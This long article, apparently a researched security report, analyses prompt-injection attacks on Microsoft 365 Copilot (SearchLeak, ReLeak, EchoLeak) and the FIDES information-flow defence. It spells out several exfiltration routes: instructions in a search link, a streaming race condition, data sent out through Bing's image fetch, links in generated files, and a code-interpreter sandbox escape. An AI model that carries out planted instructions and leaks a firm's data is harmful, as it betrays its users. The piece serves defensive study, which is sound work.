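The attack starts in Copilot Enterprise Search, which looks through a firm's emails, meetings and files. A link to the search page can include a query, which is filled in when the page opens. Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore write a link containing instructions and send it to Marta by email, Teams or any other channel. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that check for suspicious addresses were unlikely to flag it.

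Copilot received these instructions as if Marta had typed them. Spotlighting marks outside documents, and this attack used none. Copilot then searched with her permissions, which covered her mailbox, her calendar and every file she could open. The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, and Varonis used an image whose address contained data from her mailbox.

To prevent this, Copilot's software wrapped the finished answer in a label that makes a browser display markup as plain characters, so an image would appear as harmless text. But Copilot shows its answer piece by piece while the model is still writing, and the software added the label only at the end. If an answer takes eight seconds to write and the image comes after two, the browser requests the image in the third second, and the software adds the label in the ninth. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the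 result depends on which of two processes happens first.

Of the nine arrangements in the 2026 evaluation, only the one that checked replies before delivering them never leaked. This clean-up, by contrast, ran a few seconds too late.

The image policy still blocked Marta's browser from contacting the attacker's site, but it let the browser contact any site under Bing's domain. Bing has a search by image feature, in which the user gives the address of a picture and Bing's servers fetch it for analysis. The image in Copilot's answer pointed to this service and gave it an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen data included in the address. Bing fetched that address, and the attacker read the data in his server's log.

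Varonis demonstrated the theft with the title of an email, which can be sensitive because titles often contain one-time security codes. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, these codes and password-reset links often stay valid for several minutes. Marta would have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and perhaps an odd answer.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5 in its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which reported no exploitation. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The Next Web found 6.5 in both places, perhaps because the database also displays the vendor's score.

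Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* attributes the difference in scores to the click, which Microsoft counted as user action and the database did not. The arithmetic supports this. Without the click, the formula gives 7.5, as it did for EchoLeak in the same database. Counting the click lowers the ease-of-attack part of the formula from 3.89 to 2.84, so the total is 6.42 × 0.56 + 2.84 ≈ 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

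Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 and SearchLeak a score of 6.5, which makes SearchLeak look much milder than it was. Part of the gap is justified, because SearchLeak requires the user to click and EchoLeak does not. Another part comes from the scope rating, which Microsoft set to "changed" for EchoLeak and "unchanged" for SearchLeak, although both flaws let an outsider read documents that other services store. With scope rated as changed, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4.

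Varonis had already used a prefilled link to attack Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. About five months after the fix, Microsoft published an advisory on the same entry point in the business product. Varonis was surprised that the technique worked there, given the extra protection that business customers are supposed to have. A search for variants of Reprompt should have included the business product's search page.

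Varonis also found CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), an attack chain in consumer Copilot that TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026. Like SearchLeak, it began with a malicious link, but it also planted false entries in the assistant's lasting memory. Microsoft again fixed the problem on its own servers.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

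The three attack chains that Cato AI Labs published on 3 December 2026 needed no malicious link. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Colantuoni (2026) writes in *ReLeak: furto di dati tramite Microsoft 365 Copilot* that Copilot did not carry out blunt orders in the email but could still treat planted instructions as a legitimate request. Cato's researchers then had three ways to get the data out.

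The first chain again used a Markdown image and Bing. Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers passed the data to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click. Cato removed the click by delivering the instructions by email.

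Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, eight to eleven weeks after Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated. Cato's findings and Microsoft's statement can both be true, because SearchLeak needed all three of its parts. Microsoft could have stopped it without changing Bing, either by no longer running the text in a link or by cleaning up the answer sooner. Microsoft has not said which part it changed, and Cato may have used a different Bing service, but in either case data could still leave through Bing that summer.

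The second chain used the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot can create and save to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing files. Planted text made Copilot insert into such a file a link whose address contained confidential data. Microsoft's servers requested that address while processing the stored file in the background. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

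The link filter did not catch the link because it checks Copilot's answers, and the link was in a document. The image policy in Marta's browser did not block the request because it came from a Microsoft server. A firm monitoring its own network would have had little chance of connecting the leak with her question, because the data travelled from one outside server to another while she was doing something else.

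Asking Marta for permission would probably not have helped either. If Copilot had asked to save a Word file of the summary she wanted, she would have agreed.

The third chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes. The programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. Cato's researchers got around this restriction and had a program in the sandbox send confidential data straight to an outside server. In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described a separate attack in which a malicious document led to an escape from Copilot's sandbox.

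The sandbox failed for a different reason than the safeguards in EchoLeak, which worked as specified but had gaps in their specifications. The sandbox's specification was right, since code that can't reach the network can't send data over it, but the software didn't implement it correctly. A deterministic defence can therefore fail through a programming error as well as a design oversight. Customers can't tell from a documented guarantee whether a defence has either flaw.

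Assistants that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that those assistants were vulnerable.

Faisal and Antipov give the catalogue numbers and the dates of the fixes:

| Chain | CVE number | Reported | Fixed | Severity | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Before 4 June 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | Critical; 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database | None |
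| ReLeak, image through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | No confirmed score | None |
| ReLeak, link in a generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | No confirmed score | None |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Critical; 8.6 | None |

The third column gives the period in which Cato sent all three reports. Two of the three ReLeak numbers were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, meaning their full records had not yet appeared, so only the code interpreter flaw had a confirmed score.

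Antipov adds that this score was first 7.4 and rose to 8.6 on review. For a flaw that exposes confidential data beyond its own component, the formula gives 7.4 if the attack requires user action and 8.6 if it does not. Other values could produce the same scores, but the change would fit an assessor who first counted Marta's question to Copilot as an action by the victim and then decided it was not one. The same doubt applied to EchoLeak, and in both cases counting a user action lowers the score by more than a point.

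### Why a fix leaves other routes open

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak chain all ended with a browser loading an image, as Rehberger's earlier leak had. Microsoft blocked the direct route after Rehberger's leak. The later three went through Microsoft's own services, because the image policy allowed those services and some of them fetch any address they receive.

Microsoft can't simply switch such services off, because an image search has to fetch the picture it is searching for and a web page preview tool has to fetch the page. These functions were harmless as long as the person who supplied the address was the one who wanted the result. But in Copilot's answer, an outsider's text can supply the address, and Marta's browser then sends Bing what looks like an ordinary user's request.

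The link filter and the image policy also depend on the same judgement about which sites are safe. If the filter removes addresses outside Microsoft but keeps the company's own, it will leave an image that points to Bing, and the policy will then let the browser load it. A trusted site that forwards what it receives can therefore defeat both safeguards, so the second adds less protection than it would if they failed for different reasons.

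Ravia's copy of the policy, published in June 2025, already listed Bing. Anyone who knew how EchoLeak had used Teams could have asked whether other sites on the list offered a similar service. Varonis recommends checking for such services and treating every permitted site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible leak. Its advice is meant for firms that use Copilot, but they can't edit the policy on Microsoft's page, so Microsoft would have to make any changes. Customers can follow Varonis's other advice, to watch for links to Copilot's search page that contain long, encoded queries.

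Narrower permissions would remove some of the risk. Microsoft could allow only the few Bing addresses that return stored pictures, instead of every site under Bing's domain, and recheck that list whenever a service changes. It could clean up each piece of an answer before showing it, as Varonis also recommends, though this would add a short delay. Or it could stop Copilot from displaying any image whose address the model wrote. This would have stopped all the image leaks, but users would lose some pictures. It would not have stopped leaks through generated files or the code interpreter.

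Both leaks came from functions that a simple question-answering assistant lacks. An assistant that only answers on a screen has one place where a link can appear. If it can also draw diagrams, save files and run code, each function needs its own restriction, and someone has to consider how that function interacts with the services that handle its results. Faisal makes the same observation about ReLeak, and Logue's diagram is another example.

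Data can also leak through a covert channel that sends one bit at a time and needs no web address, so a filter that removed every link and image would not stop it. Twenty yes-or-no signals are enough to identify a six-digit security code, because the code has a million possible values and 20 signals can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The method would be impractical for a long document, and no one has reported a leak of this kind from Copilot.

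Finding the remaining routes is also getting easier. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Aim's team had needed about three months of reverse engineering for EchoLeak. Attackers can use the same tools, but so can Microsoft, which has the source code and can test its products before release.

### Has Microsoft made too little progress?

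A year and a half after EchoLeak, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to be harsh, but its three working attack chains are strong evidence. The most telling chain uses the oldest method, an email that makes Copilot send data out through a Markdown image. It still worked in the summer of 2026, although Microsoft had said that it protects against whole classes of leak, including variants.

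Microsoft has a better record of handling reports. It fixed SearchLeak and all three ReLeak chains before the researchers published them. It closed the most direct route, through the code interpreter, within four to seven weeks, and it also closed the other two faster than it had fixed EchoLeak. Faisal judges the remaining risk from these flaws to be close to zero, and there is no public sign that any fix has failed against the chain it was meant to stop.

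Microsoft says that ReLeak affected no customers, and Cato says it knows of none. The lack of known victims is some evidence that nobody exploited ReLeak, since criminals with a working method tend to use it widely and leave traces. It is weaker evidence against a targeted attack, in which someone steals one firm's bid and then stops. In the second ReLeak chain, the theft happened on Microsoft's servers after the victim had finished, so only Microsoft would have had the records to find it.

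Microsoft has become faster at closing a leak route once somebody reports it, but Cato objects that a stranger's email can still direct what Copilot does with a firm's data, so the next route exposes data from the day it appears. The evidence supports Cato on this point, because the same weakness led to a leak through images, files and code within a few months.

Restricting output is still worth doing. It defeated Rehberger's original method, and it forced Aim's researchers to look for a relay that they might not have found. An attacker who reaches Copilot's model today has to find a route for the data that Microsoft and the researchers who report to it have missed. But the protection has to cover every function and every trusted service, and Microsoft keeps adding more of both.

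These restrictions all depend on where an output is going. They take no account of the fact that a stranger's email led the model to write it, or that it contains the price of a confidential bid. A rule based on those two facts could block the image, the file and the network request without a separate list for each, if the software applied it at every point where data can leave.

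## How does FIDES work, and how much usefulness does it cost?

Information-flow control enforces rules of that kind by labelling data, carrying the labels through every step, and allowing an action only if the labels permit it. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical basis in 1976, and web browsers use a limited form of the technique to stop data leaking. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They called their planner FIDES, short for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System.

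Costa and colleagues trust the user, the developer's instructions, the model and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can alter data that tools fetch, such as an email or a web page, and can observe the effects of some tool calls. They assume that planted text may mislead the model, and they limit what a misled model can do.

### Labels for trust and for readers

Each piece of data gets a label with two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written the data. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read it.

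Text that draws on two sources needs a label that accounts for both. Only people who may read both sources may read the result, because it could reveal something from either. The result is untrusted if either source is. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer integrity label, which lists everyone who could have written the data. The result's list includes everyone on either source's list, since any of them may have influenced it.

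Suppose Marta, Tom and Olga may read and edit the hospital bid, and a supplier has emailed Marta and Tom. If an agent drafts a note from both, the software works out the note's label like this:

- readers: {Marta, Tom, Olga} ∩ {Marta, Tom, supplier} = {Marta, Tom}
- possible writers: {Marta, Tom, Olga} ∪ {supplier} = {Marta, Tom, Olga, supplier}
- integrity: trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted

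The supplier is not allowed to read the note because it may reveal something about the bid. Olga is not allowed to read it either, because she never received the email.

Labels that combine in this way form a mathematical lattice. One label ranks above another if it is at least as restrictive, and any two labels have a join, which is the lowest label that ranks above both. If data is either public or secret, "trusted and public" is the bottom of the lattice and "untrusted and secret" is the top. Combining "trusted and secret" with "untrusted and public" gives the top label, because the result must carry both restrictions.

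Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot answer Marco without a person's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply.

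### An agent loop that carries labels

An agent works in a loop. The planner sends the conversation so far to the model, which either requests a tool call or writes a final answer. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the conversation and starts the next round. Costa and colleagues add labels to this loop:

1. The user's request starts out as trusted and public, and each tool labels the data it returns.
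2. The label of the whole conversation is the join of the labels of its messages.
3. The model's reply, including any tool call, inherits the label of everything the model read.
4. Before running a tool, the software checks the call's labels against a policy.
5. The tool's result inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

This method is called taint tracking. The third step is deliberately crude. A model keeps no record of which sentence led to which word, so the software assumes that every sentence contributed to every word.

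Costa and colleagues build on two policies for the check in the fourth step. Under the first, which later work calls the trusted-action policy, an agent may make a consequential tool call, such as a payment or a password change, only if the call is trusted. Under the permitted-flow policy, it may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data:

readers of the channel ⊆ permitted readers of the data

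The readers of an email are its recipients, and the readers of a group chat are its members.

The permitted-flow policy alone would prevent the agent from sending data to anyone not entitled to it, though planted text could still direct the agent. The trusted-action policy alone would let Marta tell the agent to send the bid to the hospital, which is not on the list of readers, as long as no untrusted text has entered the context. The software can then treat her request as intentional. Security researchers call this robust declassification, meaning that a person can release confidential data on purpose but an attacker cannot cause its release.

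A designer can choose a different combination of policies for each tool. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email if the call met either policy. A payment had to come from a trusted context, and adding people to a calendar event had to meet both policies.

Ordinary program code makes these checks using the labels, so rewording an email does not affect them, though it can eventually get the email past a classifier such as Prompt Shields.

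### Why plain tracking soon blocks everything

Suppose Marta asks an agent to look through her inbox and then pay an invoice she approved yesterday. Once the agent reads an email from outside, its context stays untrusted for the rest of the run, so the software blocks the payment even though the email had nothing to do with it.

Reader sets shrink in the same way. If the agent reads the bid, then a salary list that only Marta and the head of personnel may see, and then a private message to Marta, only Marta is left in the intersection. From then on, the permitted-flow policy blocks the agent from sending anything based on its context to anyone else.

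Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to labels that can only become more restrictive as they spread through a system. The protection still works, but an assistant is of little use in an office if reading one email leaves it barred from doing almost anything.

### Storing untrusted text outside the context

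FIDES reduces label creep by keeping restrictive data out of the context. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares each part's label with the context's current label. If a part would make the context's label more restrictive, the planner stores it in a variable, a named slot in its memory, and puts only the variable's name in the context. For example, if a tool returns an email with a trusted date and an untrusted body, the model sees the date and a variable name in place of the body.

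The model can still use the hidden text by passing its name to a tool, and the software replaces the name with the text just before the call. If the tool sends a message, the request has a trusted label because the model made it without reading anything untrusted, but the message itself has an untrusted label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message.

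That is enough for forwarding an email but not for summarising one, so FIDES provides a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner sends it a question and the name of a variable, and its answer goes into another variable. Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models in this way in 2023. A planted instruction can still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only produce a bad answer, because it cannot send an email or pay a bill.

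Sometimes the planner needs to know what a hidden text contains to choose the next step. It can open the variable, but this makes the context untrusted. To avoid this, it can instead ask the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces the format by letting the model produce only text that fits it.

The format then becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from three options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and free text can carry any amount. A policy may therefore allow an untrusted yes or no, but not an untrusted paragraph, to influence a consequential action.

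Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The quarantined model first checks whether any of them does, and the planner receives only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. A stranger could still get a bogus meeting into the calendar at a time they chose, but could not make the agent do something else, such as forward the inbox.

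### The same request with two planners

Another of their examples is a request to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to someone as a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. Under a policy that allows a tool call only if the model made it from trusted input, the two planners fare differently:

| Step | Basic planner with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | The text enters the context, which becomes untrusted | The text goes into a variable, and the context stays trusted |
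| Summarise them | The planner's own model writes the summary | The quarantined model writes the summary into a second variable |
| Send the message | The model requests the call in an untrusted context | The model requests the call in a trusted context and gives the name of the second variable |
| Outcome | The software blocks the message | The software sends the message |

A planner that had variables but no quarantined model would also fail, because it would have to open the emails to summarise them.

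One of the three emails may contain a planted instruction. With the basic planner and no policy, that instruction could change the recipient or add other actions. With FIDES, the recipient comes from the user's request, and the planted text reaches only the quarantined model. The attacker could still make the summary empty or false. A stricter policy could also require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

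### What the guarantee leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the data that the tools can use, with the same public data but possibly different secrets. Let g be the combined effect of the steps that the agent took. The property requires that:

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data

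For a given series of steps, changing a secret doesn't change anything an outsider can see. For example, if the agent sends a supplier a message, the text is the same whatever price is in the bid.

The guarantee does not cover information leaked through the agent's choice of steps. Suppose Marta tells an agent to send a supplier the firm's public brochure if the bid is above a million euros, and otherwise to do nothing. The brochure has a public label, so the permitted-flow policy allows the agent to send it, even though the agent's decision depended on the secret bid. A supplier who knows about her instruction then learns that the bid is above a million.

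A stronger property, non-interference, would cover such cases. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. The proof also does not cover information that the timing of the agent's actions or the size of its network packets can reveal.

*SPA* (2026) describes a later design that also labels the circumstances in which a step runs. If an agent repeats a step for each item in a confidential list, the step inherits the list's label even when it copies nothing from the list. With Marta's instruction, this design would label sending the brochure as confidential because that step depended on the price.

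The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely, which would make the label too strict. Labeling an attacker's text as trusted is more dangerous, because every later check then works as designed and allows the attack.

This can happen when a developer forgets to label a tool. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers who build their own agents. In this version, data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether untrusted would be a better default. That would be safer, but it would worsen label creep, since every unlabelled tool would then restrict the agent.

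*MemLineage* (2026) calls FIDES the strongest deterministic baseline in the published literature, but says it also loses labels by erasing them at the end of each run. If an agent saves a summary of a stranger's email and reads it again next week, the summary's label needs to have been saved too. *MemLineage* stores the label with the saved text and adds a cryptographic signature, so that an attacker who can write to the store can't change the label unnoticed.

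Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answer to its own user as harmless and check only tool calls. They say developers can also check answers where that assumption is wrong, as it was in EchoLeak.

### What the AgentDojo test found

Costa and colleagues evaluated FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. In one task, the agent checks a Paris hotel's reviews and books a room if the rating is above 4. For the security tests, the researchers paired each task with every attack for the same environment and planted the attacker's instructions in data that the agent would read.

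AgentDojo does not come with labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack used it. For example, they labelled all email bodies untrusted because some attacks were in email bodies. This gives a clear test, but it also means the labels covered every place where an attack could appear, and a company labelling its own data has no list of those places.

With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped it from opening an untrusted variable and continuing. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either planner. The protection therefore came from the labels and policies, while the variables and the quarantined model mainly recovered lost usefulness.

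AgentDojo's own scoring still counted 3 successful attacks against FIDES with the policies on. Costa and colleagues arrived at zero after checking such cases by hand. In some, AgentDojo had counted a tool call that the policy blocked. In others, the policy permitted the action, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants. Some attacks only changed the wording of an answer, for instance by making the agent praise a tourist destination. Costa and colleagues excluded these because the planner's actions stayed the same and no confidential data leaked.

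The attacks were fixed texts, and newer models resist many such attacks without an added defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that three standard templates, including the family that Costa and colleagues used, succeeded in at most 5 per cent of cases against GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low number of successful attacks would therefore be weaker evidence for a defence today. The stronger argument for FIDES is that an attacker who adapts would have to find a wrong label or a harmful action that the policy allows.

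For ordinary tasks without an attack, the published completion rates, averaged over the four environments, are:

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, policies off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, policies off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, policies on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, policies on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that, with policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With policies off, FIDES's rate was 6.3 points lower than the basic planner's with o1.

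The 6.3 points measure only the loss from working with variables, not the loss from the policies, without which FIDES offers no guarantee. A customer deciding whether to protect an agent would compare the first row of the table with the last, where FIDES lowers usefulness by about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. The paper's conclusion describes the loss as modest, which is hard to reconcile with 23 points.

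### Which tasks fail, and why

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the planner can choose its steps from the request alone, and data-dependent if the right steps depend on what the tools return. Some data-independent tasks still need the quarantined model to summarise or extract text. About a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, but the share is over 40 per cent in the bank and Slack environments and at most 10 per cent in the other two.

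Many of the failures were caused by the protection itself. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, so if the planner paid every bill it read, an attacker could easily steal money with a forged one.

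Other failures came from the model. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, which needlessly made the context untrusted. It also confused variable names and did not always use the quarantined model when it needed to. The stronger o1 used these tools better, and in the travel environment with the policies on, it raised FIDES's score from 41 to 68 per cent.

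Travel was also the only environment where FIDES did worse than a basic planner under the same policies. With GPT-4o, FIDES scored 41 per cent and the basic planner 73 per cent. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. The basic planner could therefore read everything and continue, while FIDES made the model work with unnecessary variables.

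If FIDES had completed every data-independent task and no others, it would have averaged about 75 per cent over the four environments. With o1 it reached 60.8 per cent, so better planning could have gained at least 14 points without any change to the policies. Constrained decoding might also have made some data-dependent tasks possible, but the researchers left it out of the test, having found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the yes-or-no mechanism works.

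Some successes were lucky guesses. One banking task tells the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. This broke no policy because the amount was trusted data. In another task, a simpler planner that could not read descriptions found the price of a New Year's gift by picking the only payment made on 1 January. Such guesses inflate the scores a little, and they would be risky in a real bank account.

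### Ways to make the labels less restrictive

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a separate test of the FIDES policies without the rest of the system. The test added the policies to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, in a setup that also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Ordinary task completion fell from 83.7 to 33.2 per cent. The attack success rate fell from 14.1 to 0.3 per cent, and the remaining successful attacks all involved the agent's final written answer, which the software did not check. The completion rate is roughly in line with the 41.9 per cent that Costa and colleagues found for a basic planner with policies.

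The same work proposes rules about individual actions as an alternative. The software checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its destination comes from an acceptable source, so an agent may still act after reading untrusted text. Completion rose to 62.5 per cent, and 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. However, someone has to write rules that capture what users want, and the software will strictly enforce even mistaken rules.

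Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own context. Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of invented tasks, without using a language model, and measured the share of tool calls that ran under a restrictive label or introduced one. Using more agents reduced that share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents, and no arrangement entirely prevented the loss of usefulness. They conclude that developers also need safe ways to relax labels.

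More precise tracking addresses the cause of label creep. If software could tell which parts of the context influenced a reply, the reply would need only the labels of those parts. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9 per cent of runs, and no attack call got past the integrity policy. But labels based on estimates are probabilistic, so the method loses part of what made FIDES attractive.

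*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) shows why such estimates are difficult. A planted email may tell an agent to forward all later mail to an attacker. None of the email's text appears in the forwarded messages, so a search for copied words finds nothing. The paper proposes a system that replaces the suspicious email with neutral text and asks a model whether the agent would still have acted. This check runs after the action and relies on the model's judgement, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to preventing one.

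*APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels, so the tracking stays conservative, but changes what happens after a block. Instead of stopping, the software searches for a way to continue among options that someone has approved in advance. The agent can recover only through those options.

### Newer models and a planner that knows the rules

GPT-4o and o1 are now old models. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on FIDES, repeated the AgentDojo comparison with newer models, including GPT-5, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

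Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests compared FIDES with the wrong alternative. Companies rarely let an unprotected agent act freely, and many agents ask a person to approve each consequential step. The earlier tests compared an agent working alone under strict policies with one whose every request a person would approve. They instead counted the tasks each agent completed without any approval. They also counted the approvals each agent needed across all the tasks it completed, assuming a person would say yes.

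Prudentia, a new planner tested alongside FIDES, uses the same labels and policies but tells the model which tools need a trusted context and what label its context currently has. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. FIDES does not tell its model about the policies, so the model may taint its context without any information about which tools it will no longer be able to use.

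| Agent | GPT-4o, no approvals | o3-mini, no approvals | o4-mini, no approvals | GPT-5, no approvals | GPT-5, approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 28.0% | 24.3% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 38.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 42.5% | 59.1% | 59.4% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

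On all four models, FIDES completed 11 to 15 points more tasks on its own than a basic planner with the same policies, which supports the original result. FIDES gained only about 7 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a stronger model alone did little to recover the usefulness lost to the protection. Prudentia gained 30 points, but it did worse than FIDES with GPT-4o, which suggests that a model must plan well before knowing the rules helps.

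With GPT-5, FIDES's protection no longer appeared to reduce usefulness on this benchmark. Prudentia, a planner with the FIDES guarantee, completed 72.7 per cent of tasks with no approvals, while the unprotected basic agent completed 72.3 per cent with unlimited approvals. The evidence is limited to 97 simulated tasks, the researchers set the labels themselves, and Prudentia was built by people who had studied the benchmark closely.

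The extra steps add expense and delay. With GPT-4o, the only model for which Kolluri and colleagues estimated prices, a task cost 0.4 to 1.1 US cents with the basic labelled planner, 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia, depending on the environment. They had not tried to reduce these costs. A few cents is little for a task that saves an employee several minutes, but the total is large for a service that answers millions of short questions.

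They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of the software-project site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. Planted text diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The tasks suited the method, because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading what strangers have written.

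For tasks that depend on untrusted text, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the text before the model reads it. If a trustworthy colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each job separately. The software then treats the email as trusted, and the agent can carry out the whole list.

Endorsement moves the security decision to the user. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and stop an attack. Marta can approve a payment by checking the amount and recipient, but before endorsing a long email, she would have to read it closely enough to find a single planted sentence.

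## Would FIDES have stopped EchoLeak, and does Copilot use it?

FIDES as published might not have stopped EchoLeak. It checks an agent's tool calls, but the stolen data left when Marta's browser displayed an answer. If FIDES also treated loading an outside image as sending data out, it would have blocked the leak however the stranger worded his email. Both conclusions are inferences from FIDES's rules, because Costa and colleagues tested it on simulated agents, not on Copilot.

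### The label on Marta's answer

When Marta asks how many days of holiday she can carry over, Copilot's context contains her question, the leave policy, the summary of the hospital bid from earlier in the chat, and one section of the stranger's email. Under the FIDES rules, her question is trusted and public. The leave policy is trusted, and all staff may read it. The summary has the same permitted readers as the bid: Marta, Tom and Olga. The email is untrusted, and only its sender and recipient may read it. The answer's label combines all four:

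- readers: everyone ∩ all staff ∩ {Marta, Tom, Olga} ∩ {Marta, stranger} = {Marta}
- integrity: trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted

This label records that an outsider may have influenced the answer and that no outsider is allowed to read it, which are the facts that mattered in the attack. But the software has to keep the label on the bid summary from one question to the next, because the price entered the context in an earlier answer.

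In the published design, however, nothing acts on this label, because the software checks only tool calls and the answer is not a tool call. Costa and colleagues write that a developer can instead run the check as soon as the planner chooses any action, which would include the final answer.

### Why an earlier check is not enough

If Microsoft had moved the check in this way, the permitted-flow policy would have allowed the software to display the answer, because the channel is Marta's screen and she may read the answer. Her browser would then have requested the image, sending the price of the bid outside the firm.

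The trusted-action policy would have blocked the answer because untrusted text had influenced it. But it would also have blocked the summary of a client's email that Marta had asked for, and the assistant would be of little use if it couldn't report what an email says.

The check works only if the software treats the image as a separate channel. Marta reads the text, but whoever runs the image's server receives its address:

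{Marta, owner of the server} ⊄ {Marta}

The permitted-flow policy then blocks the image and lets the text through. In its article on information-flow control, Microsoft similarly proposes treating links to sites "not explicitly allow-listed" as public channels. Only public data may go through a public channel.

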